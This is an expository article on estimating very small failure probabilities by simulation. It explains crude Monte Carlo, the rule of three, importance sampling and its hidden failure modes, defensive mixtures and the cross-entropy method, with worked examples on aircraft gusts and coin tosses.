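# Importance sampling and multilevel splitting for estimating very small failure probabilities

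## Why can ordinary simulation not measure very small probabilities?

Importance sampling and multilevel splitting are two families of statistical methods that use computer simulation to estimate the probability of an event that almost never happens. The event is usually a failure, such as two aircraft colliding, radiation getting through a shield, a communication network splitting into disconnected parts, or an insurer going bankrupt. Tuffin (2015), in *Rare event simulation applied to dependability analysis*, puts many of these probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-10}$, and some lower still. The mathematical models behind them are often too complicated to solve by formula or by numerical methods, so the probabilities have to be estimated by simulation. The most natural way to do this is to run the model repeatedly and count the failures, but rarer failures require more runs, and probabilities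 this small require billions. Importance sampling and splitting can give a usable estimate with far fewer.

### What a failure probability is made of

Estimating the probability that an aircraft collision-avoidance system fails requires three things. The first is a base distribution, which specifies what varies from one encounter to the next (gusts of wind, sensor errors, the other pilot's manoeuvres) and with what probabilities. The second is a simulator, a program that stands in for reality and turns one draw of those random inputs into an outcome (here, the paths of two aircraft). The third is a failure condition, a rule that determines which outcomes count as failures. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) give such a rule for this system, under which a failure occurs if at any moment the two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart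 horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically.

The failure probability is then the probability that the system meets the failure condition when its inputs follow the base distribution. Write $x$ for one full set of random inputs, $\pi(x)$ for its probability density under the base distribution, and $I(x)$ for a marker that equals 1 if the simulator's run on $x$ ends in failure and 0 if it does not. The failure probability $p$ is the average of that marker:

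$$p = \mathbb{E}[I(x)] = \int I(x)\,\pi(x)\,dx$$

All three ingredients enter the integral. A stormier distribution of gusts gives a different $p$, and so does a limit of 1,000 feet in place of 500. An avoidance system has no failure probability by itself, only one relative to a stated distribution and a stated rule. (Whether the simulator is faithful to real aircraft is a separate matter, and more runs of the same simulator do not settle it.)

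### What it costs to count

The simplest way to estimate $p$ is crude Monte Carlo, which draws inputs from the base distribution, runs the simulator on each, and divides the number of failures by the number of runs. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam got the idea from solitaire. In recollections that Eckhardt (1987) quotes, Ulam spent a lot of time trying to calculate the chance of a successful game by combinatorics, then wondered whether it would be more practical to lay out a hundred games and count the successes. He immediately thought of neutron diffusion, and described the idea to John von Neumann in 1946.

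A hundred games will do if a fair share of them succeed. To see what goes wrong when successes are rare, let $I_1, \dots, I_n$ be the markers from $n$ independent runs, so that the estimate is $\hat p = (I_1 + \dots + I_n)/n$. Its expected value is exactly $p$, so the method has no bias. For the variance, note that a marker is 0 or 1 and therefore equals its own square. So $\mathbb{E}[I^2] = p$, and the variance of one marker is $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$. Variances of independent runs add up, and dividing the sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$, which gives

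$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

For a rare event this looks harmless, because a tiny $p$ makes a tiny variance. With $p = 10^{-6}$ and 10,000 runs, the standard deviation of the estimate is only $10^{-5}$. That is still ten times the probability it is supposed to measure. The useful yardstick is the relative error, the standard deviation of the estimator divided by the probability it estimates:

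$$r = \frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

For a fixed number of runs, as L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin (2006) show in *Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation*, this quantity grows without limit as $p$ goes to zero. Turned round, the formula gives the number of runs that a chosen relative error demands:

$$n \approx \frac{1}{p\,r^2}$$

For $p = 10^{-6}$ and $r = 10\%$, that is $1/(10^{-6} \times 10^{-2}) = 10^8$ runs.

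The expected number of failures is $np$, which the formula sets equal to $1/r^2$, so a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, however rare they are. Each failure takes $1/p$ runs on average. Reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many runs, as Kahn and Mann (1957) note in *Monte Carlo*, a paper for the RAND Corporation. The table shows this calculation for three probabilities, assuming that one run takes one second on one processor.

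| Failure probability | Average runs per failure | Runs for 10% relative error | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | $10^3$ | $10^5$ | 28 hours |
| $10^{-6}$ | $10^6$ | $10^8$ | 3.2 years |
| $10^{-9}$ | $10^9$ | $10^{11}$ | 3,200 years |

A thousand processors would bring the middle row down to about 28 hours, but the last row would still take more than three years. These figures are also on the lenient side, since a relative error of 10% is one standard deviation. Someone who wants a 95% confidence interval reaching 10% to either side needs about 3.8 times as many runs. (Tuffin defines relative error by the interval's half-width, which is why his formula for $n$ carries this extra factor.)

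With too few runs, the estimate is usually zero and otherwise far too high. Suppose $p = 10^{-6}$ and the budget is 100,000 runs. About nine times in ten, no run fails and the estimate is zero. Otherwise, at least one run fails and the estimate is $10^{-5}$ or more, at least ten times too high. Because the estimator is unbiased, the average over all these cases is correct, but no single estimate is close to $p$. The usual error bars don't help either. They are calculated from the variance of the observed markers, so if every marker is zero, the confidence interval runs from 0 to 0. Tuffin warns that for rare events this is the result one will mostly get.

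### What zero failures prove

A run of successes is still evidence, and there is an exact way to say how much. If the failure probability is $p$, then $n$ independent trials all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. Now look for the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is approximately $-p$, so the answer is $p \approx 3/n$. Any larger failure probability would have produced at least one failure with probability above 95%. Statisticians call this 95% upper confidence bound, $3/n$, the rule of three. At $n = 30$ it gives 10%, compared with an exact value of 9.5%, and the approximation improves as $n$ grows.

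This derivation applies to both simulated and real flights, as long as the trials are independent and all drawn from the distribution in question. The rule is well known in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented it to their fellow surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. A hundred operations without a complication are compatible with a complication rate of 3%. Real trials bound the real probability for the conditions under which they took place, while simulated trials bound only the probability that the simulator implies.

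Showing that a failure probability is below some bound takes far fewer trials than estimating it. To claim with 95% confidence that the probability is below $10^{-6}$ takes three million trials without a failure, compared with the hundred million in the previous calculation. For a bound of $10^{-9}$, it still takes three billion. The system's true failure probability must also be well below the bound for the test to be likely to pass. If it were exactly $10^{-6}$, three million trials would produce at least one failure 95% of the time, and even at $10^{-7}$ they would do so about a quarter of the time.

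The value $3/n$ is the pessimistic end of a range that extends down to zero, so it should not be read as a best guess. A million runs without a failure give the same bound whether the system fails once in a million runs on average or cannot fail. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* cautions that when an analyst combines several such bounds into one probability, the pessimism compounds and the result no longer corresponds to the 5% level of the original rule.

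### Finding failures is a different task from measuring them

An optimiser can search for failures directly by adjusting the gusts and sensor errors until the simulated aircraft come too close. This often takes a small fraction of the runs that random draws would need. Finding failures this way is valuable, but it does not measure how probable they are. Corso and colleagues separate three tasks in safety validation, the work of checking that a system behaves safely in its environment.

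- **Falsification** looks for any input $x$ that makes the system fail. It needs a simulator and a failure condition but no base distribution, since one counterexample is as good as another.
- **Most-likely failure analysis** looks for the failing input with the highest density $\pi(x)$. Here the base distribution enters, though only to rank failures against each other.
- **Failure probability estimation** computes $p$, which means adding up $\pi(x)$ over every failing input there is.

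A system's failure probability can be far larger than the probability of its most likely single failure. Suppose a machine has 100 sensors, each drops out independently with probability 1%, and the machine fails when three or more drop out together. The most likely failures are those in which exactly three particular sensors drop out and the other 97 work. Each of these has probability $0.01^3 \times 0.99^{97}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-7}$. But there are 161,700 ways to pick three sensors out of 100, and failures with more than three dropouts add to the total. The machine's failure probability is therefore about 8%, some 200,000 times the probability of its most likely single failure.

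Suppose a falsification tool has searched this machine and returned a list of 1,000 distinct failures. The length of the list mostly reflects how long the tool ran. If the sensors were a thousand times more reliable, the tool could return the same list, because the same combinations would fail and only their probabilities would change. Adding up the probabilities of the listed failures gives a lower bound on $p$, here at most 0.0004, but it leaves out every failure the search did not find. With continuous inputs such as wind speed, the list does not give even a useful lower bound, because any single exact value has probability zero. The failure probability depends on the size of the failing region around each point, which the list does not include.

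A list of failures from crude Monte Carlo gives a probability because the analyst knows that the inputs were drawn from the base distribution and how many draws did not fail. A search aimed at failures discards both pieces of information. Any faster estimation method has to push the simulation towards failure, as a search does, while recording how strongly it did so.

### Two remedies from radiation shielding

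Two ways to keep that record emerged in the late 1940s. Kahn and Mann explain both by estimating how often a pair of dice totals three (the true probability is 1/18). The first method loads the dice so that a one and a two each come up with probability 1/3 instead of 1/6. A total of three then comes up four times as often, so the count is multiplied by 1/4. For the same number of tosses, the percentage error falls by slightly more than half. This method, importance sampling, draws from an altered distribution, called the proposal distribution, and corrects each result with an importance weight, which is 1/4 in the example.

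The second remedy leaves the dice unchanged and checks the experiment partway through. If the first die shows three or more, the total cannot be three, so there is no point in tossing the second. In a longer simulation, the analyst stops some of the runs that drift away from the event and splits the promising ones into several copies, each with a share of the original's weight. Multilevel splitting does this at a series of levels that mark stages on the way to failure. At each level it estimates only the chance of reaching the next, which is large enough to measure by plain counting. The product of these chances is the estimate of $p$.

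Importance sampling and splitting both came from the problem of calculating how much radiation penetrates a thick shield. A simulated particle enters on one side and collides with atom after atom, and in a good shield hardly any particles come out the other side. In Kahn (1948), *Particle histories for plane slabs*, Herman Kahn of RAND was already trying to reduce the computation by finding a compromise between many easily calculated particle histories and fewer complicated ones. Andral (2022), *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*, finds the idea of importance sampling in two papers of June 1949, one by Kahn and one by the physicist Gerald Goertzel, under the name "quota sampling". Kahn's 1949 paper already has the modern formula. The name changed within a year at Goertzel's suggestion, partly because statisticians used "quota sampling" for something else. W. Edwards Deming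 pointed out at the time that sampling experts in the social sciences had long known the method in various forms.

Later writers, including L'Ecuyer and colleagues, usually trace splitting to a paper by Kahn and Theodore Harris on particle transmission, from a symposium held in Los Angeles in the summer of 1949 and published in 1951. Kahn and Mann credit von Neumann and Ulam with both the idea and the name. They say splitting is the better choice when the person doing the calculation has a good sense of which regions matter, but the values come from a complicated process with no explicit formula for the sampling distribution, which makes that distribution hard to alter directly. Splitting still works because they can wait to see which region a run enters before deciding how many copies to make.

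## How does importance sampling work, and how can it miss a failure?

The correction that worked for the loaded dice works for any simulator. The analyst chooses a proposal distribution with density $q(x)$, draws inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from it, and runs the simulator on each. Every failure then gets an importance weight, the density of its input under the base distribution divided by the density under the proposal:

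$$w(x) = \frac{\pi(x)}{q(x)}$$

The estimate is the average of these weights, with a zero for every run that does not fail:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,w(x_i)$$

To see that this has no bias, take the expected value of one term under the proposal. The density $q$ cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[I(x)\,w(x)] = \int I(x)\,\frac{\pi(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx = \int I(x)\,\pi(x)\,dx = p$$

The cancellation works only where $q(x)$ is above zero, so the proposal must give positive density to every failure-causing input that can occur under the base distribution. Statisticians call this the support condition. Inputs that don't cause a failure can have zero density without biasing the estimate.

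The choice of $q$ leaves the expected value alone and changes the variance. Since $I^2 = I$, the expected square of one term is $\int I w^2 q\,dx$, which equals $\int I w\,\pi\,dx$. Hence

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[I(x)\,w(x)] - p^2\right)$$

Setting $q = \pi$ makes every weight 1, so the variance is the same as for crude Monte Carlo, $p(1-p)/n$. Other proposals lower the variance when their weights are small on the failures and raise it when those weights are large.

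### The perfect proposal and why nobody can use it

One proposal brings the variance down to zero. It is the base distribution conditioned on failure:

$$q^*(x) = \frac{I(x)\,\pi(x)}{p}$$

Every draw from $q^*$ is a failure and every weight equals $p$, so a single run returns the exact answer. The trouble is that computing the weight requires the density $q^*$, and its normalising constant is $p$, the unknown. (Some algorithms can produce draws from $q^*$ without knowing $p$, but without the weights those draws do not add up to a probability.)

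Still, a good proposal approximates $q^*$ by concentrating its draws where failures are most probable under the base distribution, in roughly the right proportions. Biondini (2015), in *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling*, calls choosing the proposal the hardest step and warns that a bad one can give an estimate with much larger variance than crude Monte Carlo.

### Exponential tilting

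The classical way to build a proposal starts from a score function $s(x)$, a number that tells how close an input comes to failure. Exponential tilting multiplies the base density by a factor that grows with the score:

$$q_\theta(x) = \frac{e^{\theta s(x)}\,\pi(x)}{M(\theta)}, \qquad M(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[e^{\theta s(x)}\right]$$

The weight is then $w(x) = M(\theta)\,e^{-\theta s(x)}$. If failure means the score reaches a threshold $c$, every failure has a weight of at most $M(\theta)\,e^{-\theta c}$. A common choice of $\theta$ makes the average score under the proposal equal to $c$.

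When the score is the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, tilting gives a biased coin. Biondini considers the probability that 100 tosses of a fair coin give at least 85 heads. The exact probability is $2.4 \times 10^{-13}$. The best coin for the simulation lands heads with probability 0.85, because when a fair coin gives at least 85 heads, it is by far most likely to give exactly 85. With the biased coin, a few hundred sequences of 100 tosses give a relative error of 10%, whereas a fair coin would need more than $10^{14}$ sequences.

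A normal distribution makes the arithmetic easy to follow all the way. Suppose that the only random input is a sideways gust $Z$, measured in standard deviations and positive when it blows from the right, with a standard normal distribution. The aircraft fails when $Z > 5$, which has probability $2.87 \times 10^{-7}$. Tilting a standard normal with $s(x) = x$ moves its mean to $\theta$ and leaves its spread alone, so $\theta = 5$ gives a normal distribution with mean 5 and weight

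$$w(x) = e^{12.5 - 5x}$$

About half the draws now exceed 5, and each of these contributes at most $e^{-12.5}$, or $3.7 \times 10^{-6}$. Multiplying the weight by the standard normal density $\varphi(x)$ gives $e^{25}\varphi(x+5)$, so the expected square of one term is $e^{25}\,P(Z > 10)$. The relative variance per draw (the variance of one term divided by $p^2$) is therefore

$$\frac{e^{25}\,P(Z>10)}{p^2} - 1 = \frac{5.49 \times 10^{-13}}{8.22 \times 10^{-14}} - 1 \approx 5.7$$

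The number of draws needed is the variance of a single draw, divided by its squared mean and by the square of the desired relative error. For a 10% relative error, importance sampling needs about 570 draws, compared with $3.5 \times 10^8$ for crude Monte Carlo.

The remaining variance arises because the proposal's shape doesn't match the tail of the base distribution. Half the draws fall below 5 and contribute nothing, and many of the others land too far above it. Under the base distribution, gusts above 5 exceed it by only 0.19 on average, while the proposal's draws have a spread of about 1. An exponential distribution that starts at 5 and has density $5e^{-5(x-5)}$ follows the normal tail much more closely. Its relative variance is about 0.005, so one draw is typically within 7% of the right answer. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to thousands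 of inputs by sampling from an exponential distribution in the direction that leads into the failure region.

### A gust from the other side

Now suppose a strong gust from either side causes the aircraft to fail, so the failure condition is $|Z| > 5$ and the probability doubles to $5.73 \times 10^{-7}$. The analyst has only thought about gusts from the right, and keeps the normal proposal with mean 5.

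A draw from this proposal falls below $-5$ only if it lands more than ten standard deviations below the mean. The probability of that is $7.6 \times 10^{-24}$, so even a million draws will practically never include one. The resulting estimate is accurate for the right-hand tail but omits the left, so it comes out at about $2.87 \times 10^{-7}$, half the true value. With 570 draws, the 95% confidence interval computed from the observed weights extends about 20% to either side and excludes the true value. With a million draws, the apparent relative error falls to 0.24%, but the estimate is still about half the true value.

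The estimator is nevertheless unbiased, since a normal density is positive everywhere and the support condition holds. To balance the books, the failures it almost never draws carry monstrous weights. At $x = -5$ the weight is $e^{37.5}$, or $1.9 \times 10^{16}$. If one such draw did turn up among 570, the estimated "probability" would be at least $3 \times 10^{13}$. The true relative variance includes these cases. The left tail adds $e^{25}\,P(Z > 0)$ to the expected square, which gives

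$$\frac{e^{25}\,[P(Z>10) + P(Z>0)]}{p^2} \approx \frac{3.6 \times 10^{10}}{3.3 \times 10^{-13}} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{23}$$

Crude Monte Carlo has a relative variance of $1.7 \times 10^6$ on the same problem. The proposal that improved on crude Monte Carlo by a factor of 600,000 on the one-sided problem is about $10^{16}$ times worse than it here by this measure. Nothing in the output shows this.

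The exponential proposal would cause the same error more obviously. It has no density below 5, which breaks the support condition, so its estimate settles on half the probability however long it runs. Li and colleagues object to an earlier proposal of this kind because it puts no draws beyond an approximate failure boundary that the real failure region may cross. They add a second branch that covers the other side. This corrects for an imprecise boundary near a known failure mode but does not address a separate failure mode elsewhere.

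Proposals with good theory behind them can fail in the same way. Large deviations theory, which studies how fast the probabilities of extreme events shrink, identifies the most probable way for a rare event to happen, and tilting the sampling distribution towards it had worked very well in many applications. In *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, Glasserman and Wang (1997) constructed cases in which this method provably performs badly. As the event becomes rarer, the variance in some cases shrinks more slowly than that of a naive estimator, and in others it grows or is infinite. In all their examples the event can happen in more than one way, and their replacement estimators give explicit weight to the less probable ways that the theory's leading term ignores.

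A neglected failure mode can make the variance very large even if it contributes little to the failure probability. Suppose the aircraft withstands gusts from the left up to 6 instead of 5. Those gusts then make up only 0.3% of the failure probability, so a run that misses them is off by 0.3%, but the relative variance is still about $1.4 \times 10^{23}$. The variance therefore does not measure the practical harm, and an analyst who sees a small empirical variance cannot tell whether the run has missed 0.3% of the failure probability or half of it. *A Large Deviations Perspective on the Efficiency of Multilevel Splitting* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1998) uses the term "apparent bias" for an unbiased estimator that looks biased with high probability, and notes that pushing simulations too hard towards an event can produce it.

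The plain tilt is safe if the whole failure region lies beyond a flat boundary that passes through the region's most probable point and is perpendicular to the line from the centre of the base distribution to that point. A failure region of gusts above 5 satisfies this dominating-point condition, but one with gusts on both sides violates it. With one input, anyone can see whether the condition holds. Li and colleagues, whose own analysis needs a weaker condition of this kind, say that such global assumptions are hard to verify in high dimensions.

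### Why weights degenerate

A proposal can differ from $q^*$ by missing failure modes, but also through small errors spread over many inputs. When inputs are independent, the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its inputs, so a trajectory of 1,000 time steps multiplies 1,000 weights. These products quickly spread over a wide range, and a few draws end up with nearly all the weight while the rest contribute almost nothing. Statisticians call this weight degeneracy.

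Suppose the simulator in the one-sided gust example has 100 more normal inputs that do not affect failure. The analyst does not know this and shifts the mean of each by half a standard deviation. Each shift multiplies the expected square of the estimator by only $e^{0.25}$, or 1.28, but all 100 together multiply it by $e^{25}$, or $7 \times 10^{10}$. Reaching a relative error of 10% then takes $5 \times 10^{13}$ draws according to the variance formula, over 100,000 times as many as crude Monte Carlo needs.

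Widening the distributions is even less safe than shifting them, although it appeals to an analyst who does not know in which direction failure lies, because it makes larger gusts from both sides more common. Doubling the standard deviation of one irrelevant normal input multiplies the expected square by 1.51, and doing it to 100 such inputs multiplies it by nearly $10^{18}$. Biondini remarks that beyond one dimension the best amount of widening is typically none.

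Having many inputs does no harm if the proposal changes them in the right way. Li and colleagues simulate a noisy two-variable system over 2,000 time steps and shift all 4,000 random inputs towards the single most probable failing trajectory. This greatly improves on crude Monte Carlo, although the relative error still grows slowly as the event becomes rarer. For normal inputs, the loss from a mistaken shift depends only on the shift's total length, so 100 shifts of 0.5 at right angles to each other cause the same loss as one shift of 5.

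Analysts usually monitor degeneracy through the effective sample size, which estimates how many equally weighted draws would be as informative as the weighted ones. For a failure probability the relevant quantities are the contributions $v_i = I(x_i)\,w(x_i)$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i v_i\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}$$

If $k$ failures all have the same weight, $n_{\text{eff}} = k$, and if one failure has a much larger weight than the rest, it is close to 1. In the one-sided gust problem, 570 draws give an effective sample size of about 85. The same 570 draws also give about 85 in the two-sided problem, because the formula uses only the weights that the run produced. So although a low value is good evidence of trouble, a high value doesn't rule out a missed failure mode.

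### How many draws does a proposal need?

Since the variance can be astronomically large because of failures that hardly matter, it is a poor guide to the number of draws. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, replace it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For a rare event, the relevant divergence is that between the perfect proposal and the actual one:

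$$D = \mathbb{E}_{q^*}\!\left[\ln\frac{q^*(x)}{q(x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\ln\frac{w(x)}{p}\;\middle|\;\text{failure}\right]$$

They prove that about $e^D$ draws are both necessary and sufficient for the estimate of $p$ to have a small relative error, if the logarithm of the weight varies little between failures. Their bounds identify this threshold but don't give a precise error for a given number of draws.

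For crude Monte Carlo, every weight is 1, so $D = -\ln p$ and $e^D = 1/p$, the average number of runs per failure. In the one-sided gust problem, $1/p$ is 3.5 million. The tilted proposal has $D \approx 1.6$, so $e^D$ is about 5. The 100 useless shifts add 12.5 to $D$ and raise $e^D$ to 1.4 million, which removes most of the gain over crude Monte Carlo.

Long trajectories can require very many samples, because the number needed grows exponentially with $D$, and $D$ adds up over independent steps. Chatterjee and Diaconis consider sequences from a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The analyst studies them by tossing a fair coin and reweighting the results. Each toss adds about 0.08 to $D$, so sequences of a hundred tosses require a sample of at least several thousand sequences, and sequences of a thousand tosses require more than $10^{35}$.

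They use the hundred-toss version to show how badly the empirical variance performs as a check. The quantity to estimate was a total probability, known to be exactly 1. As the sample grew to a million, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout, and comparing it with the actual error showed that it gave false assurance. They also prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size, the same for every problem, by which the variance estimate will probably have dropped below that tolerance. A problem can need arbitrarily many draws, so such a check cannot be sound in general. (The sample size in the proof is absurdly large, over $10^{303}$ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem is an objection in principle.)

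As an alternative, they suggest calculating the largest weight's share of the total weight, averaging it over repeated runs, and trusting the estimate once this average falls below something like 1%. This check did detect the problem with the coins. But they also give a counterexample, in which half the probability sits on one point out of $N$ and the proposal picks all points equally often. With many draws, but far fewer than $N$, the run usually misses that point and the remaining weights look even, so the estimate passes the check. The check misses the gust from the left for the same reason.

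The two-sided gust problem also breaks the proviso about the logarithm of the weight. Here $D$ is about 27 and $e^D$ is about $5 \times 10^{11}$, yet a trillion draws would miss the left tail. This happens because $D$ averages the logarithms over two separate groups, gusts from the right with tiny weights and gusts from the left with huge ones. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact criterion that handles this case. The estimate converges to $p$ in relative terms if and only if $w(x)/(np)$ becomes negligible for a failure drawn at random from the base distribution. Half of all failures here have $w(x)/p$ above $3 \times 10^{22}$, so $n$ has to be far larger than that. The criterion also lets us ignore a failure mode whose share of the failures shrinks to zero, which agrees with common sense, whereas a criterion based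 on the variance does not.

Beh and colleagues also prove that the number of failures in a run can grow without limit even though the estimate does not converge. In the two-sided problem, half the draws are failures, and all of those failures come from the right side.

A proposal with a small divergence can still give an estimate with infinite variance. In the one-sided problem, the normal distribution closest to $q^*$ has a mean of 5.19 and a standard deviation of only 0.18. Its $e^D$ is about 1.5, lower than the tilt's. But its tail is so much thinner than the base distribution's that the weights grow fast enough with gust strength to make the variance infinite. Beh and colleagues prove this for high thresholds in general. They conjecture that once there are enough draws for both methods to work, crude Monte Carlo may converge faster than this proposal.

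### Mixing proposals

An analyst who knows about both failure modes can easily fix this by drawing half the gusts from a normal distribution with mean 5 and half from one with mean $-5$, and computing every weight with the density of the mixture. By symmetry, the relative variance returns to 5.7. *Efficient importance sampling for Monte Carlo evaluation of exceedance probabilities* (Chan and Lai, 2007) uses mixtures of tilted distributions to address the counterexamples of Glasserman and Wang.

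The weights should use the density of the mixture, because averaging two separate importance sampling estimates, one from each normal distribution, would keep the enormous variance of both. Biondini recommends the balance heuristic, which divides the base density of each draw by the average density of all the proposals, weighted by the number of draws from each. A gust of $-5$ then gets an ordinary weight whichever distribution produced it, because one of the two produces such gusts often.

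For failure modes that nobody has thought of, Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed keeping the base distribution itself as one component. With a share $\alpha$ of draws from the base distribution and the rest from $q$, the weight becomes

$$w(x) = \frac{\pi(x)}{\alpha\,\pi(x) + (1-\alpha)\,q(x)} \le \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

No weight can exceed $1/\alpha$, so the method never needs more than about $1/\alpha$ times as many draws as crude Monte Carlo. With $\alpha = 0.1$, this protection raises the number of draws for the one-sided problem only from about 570 to 640. The table gives the figures for the two-sided problem.

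| Proposal for $\lvert Z\rvert > 5$ | Chance that a draw falls below $-5$ | Draws for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution (crude Monte Carlo) | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.7 \times 10^8$ |
| Normal with mean 5 | $7.6 \times 10^{-24}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 10% base distribution, 90% normal with mean 5 | $2.9 \times 10^{-8}$ | $8.7 \times 10^8$ |
| Half normal with mean 5, half with mean $-5$ | 0.25 | 570 |

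The defensive mixture removes the catastrophic variance but rarely samples the left tail, because it draws strong gusts from the left only a tenth as often as crude Monte Carlo does. In 97 cases out of 100, an analyst who stops after a million draws will have seen none of these gusts and will report half the failure probability with a small error bar.

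## How is a good sampling distribution found when the failure region is unknown?

In the gust example, a simple formula defined failure, so the analyst could centre one proposal on 5 and another on −5. A real simulator may have hundreds of random inputs, and nobody knows beforehand which combinations lead to failure. The analyst then has to work out a proposal from simulation runs, but runs from the base distribution almost never fail. The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein introduced in 1999, addresses this problem by starting with a milder event and gradually making it more extreme.

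### The cross-entropy method

The analyst first chooses a family of proposals $q_v$, such as normal distributions with an adjustable mean $v$. The aim is to find the member with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the perfect proposal $q^*$:

$$D(v) = \mathbb{E}_{q^*}[\ln q^*(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{q^*}[\ln q_v(x)]$$

This is the divergence that Chatterjee and Diaconis tied to the number of draws, so a smaller $D$ usually means a cheaper estimate. The first term does not depend on $v$. Substituting $q^* = I\pi/p$ into the second shows that minimising $D$ is the same as maximising

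$$\frac{1}{p}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[I(x)\ln q_v(x)\right]$$

The unknown $p$ only scales this expression, so it has no effect on which $v$ is best. The analyst can estimate the expectation from draws $x_i$ of any other proposal, with the usual importance weights, and then maximise $\sum_i I(x_i)\,w(x_i)\ln q_v(x_i)$. This is ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting, except that only the failures count as data and each counts in proportion to its weight. For normal distributions with a fixed spread of 1, $\ln q_v(x)$ is $-(x-v)^2/2$ plus a constant, and setting the derivative to zero gives

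$$v = \frac{\sum_i I(x_i)\,w(x_i)\,x_i}{\sum_i I(x_i)\,w(x_i)}$$

The new mean is the weighted average of the failed samples. Rubinstein's earlier method minimised the variance directly, which generally requires a complicated numerical optimisation.

The formula is useless if no draw fails, since it then divides zero by zero. De Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, describe how a series of levels solves this:

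1. Draw a sample from the current proposal (in the first round, the base distribution), run the simulator on each draw, and rank the draws by score.
2. Set the level so that a chosen fraction of the draws, typically the best 1% to 10%, reaches it. If this level lies beyond the failure threshold, use the threshold instead.
3. Refit $v$ to these "elite" draws with the formula above, treating each of them as a failure. The weights still compare the current proposal with the base distribution.
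4. Repeat with the new proposal until the level equals the failure threshold.
5. Draw a fresh and usually much larger sample from the last proposal, and compute the importance sampling estimate from it.

In the one-sided gust problem, the aircraft fails when $Z > 5$, and the score is $Z$ itself. This example uses an elite fraction of 10% and exact averages instead of sampled ones. In the first round, a tenth of the standard normal draws exceed 1.28, and those draws average 1.75. In the second round, a tenth of the draws from a normal distribution with mean 1.75 exceed 3.04. The weights correct for the shift, so the new mean is the average of gusts above 3.04 under the base distribution, which is 3.32.

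| Round | Mean of proposal | Chance that a draw exceeds 5 | Level | Refitted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.0006 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 0.046 | 4.60 | 4.80 |
| 4 | 4.80 | 0.42 | 5 | 5.19 |

The final proposal has mean 5.19 and needs about 570 draws for a relative error of 10%, the same number as the tilt to 5 that the analyst chose by hand. With 1,000 draws per round, the search and the estimate together take fewer than 5,000 runs, compared with $3.5 \times 10^8$ for crude Monte Carlo.

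When there are several inputs, the method also shows which ones matter. De Boer and colleagues estimate the probability that the shortest route through a small network of five links with random lengths is longer than 2. Five rounds of 1,000 draws raised the mean length of the first link from 0.25 to 1.69, but that of the third only from 0.10 to 0.13. A final sample of 100,000 draws gave a probability of $1.34 \times 10^{-5}$ with a relative error of 3%. Crude Monte Carlo took $10^8$ draws and about 2,000 times as much computing time to reach the same accuracy.

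### Elite draws from one side only

The score function determines which failures the search finds. Suppose again that a gust beyond 5 from either side causes a failure. Gusts from the right bring the two aircraft steadily closer, but gusts from the left have no visible effect until they pass 5. Nearly all the elite draws in the first round then come from the right, and the search goes through the same four rounds as before. The final proposal misses the left side, so the estimate is half the true value.

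Scoring both sides equally, with $|Z|$, causes a different problem for this family. The elite draws from the two sides cancel out, so the mean stays near zero and the level gets stuck at about 1.64, which the analyst can see. Fitting the spread as well as the mean solves the problem here, because the proposal widens to a standard deviation of 5.2 and covers both sides. Reaching a 10% relative error then takes about 2,700 draws.

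*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on a problem with two normal inputs, two separate places where failure is most likely, and probabilities as low as about $10^{-24}$. When the sampling distribution had to be a single normal distribution, the method found only one of the two places. Its estimates were about 50% too low, although the relative error computed from the draws was below 5% in most cases. A mixture of two normal distributions gave good estimates.

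A mixture can cover several failure modes, but its components can still crowd into the same one. In *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025), the components start from different random positions, and each contributes its own best draws to the elite so that no single component dominates the search. On a standard test function with four failure modes and a probability of $6.4 \times 10^{-5}$, an earlier cross-entropy mixture found only two of the modes. The new method found all four, and its relative error was 4.5% with four components and 200 draws from each per round. With only two components the error was 34%, and an analyst who doesn't know how many failure modes exist can't tell how many components are enough.

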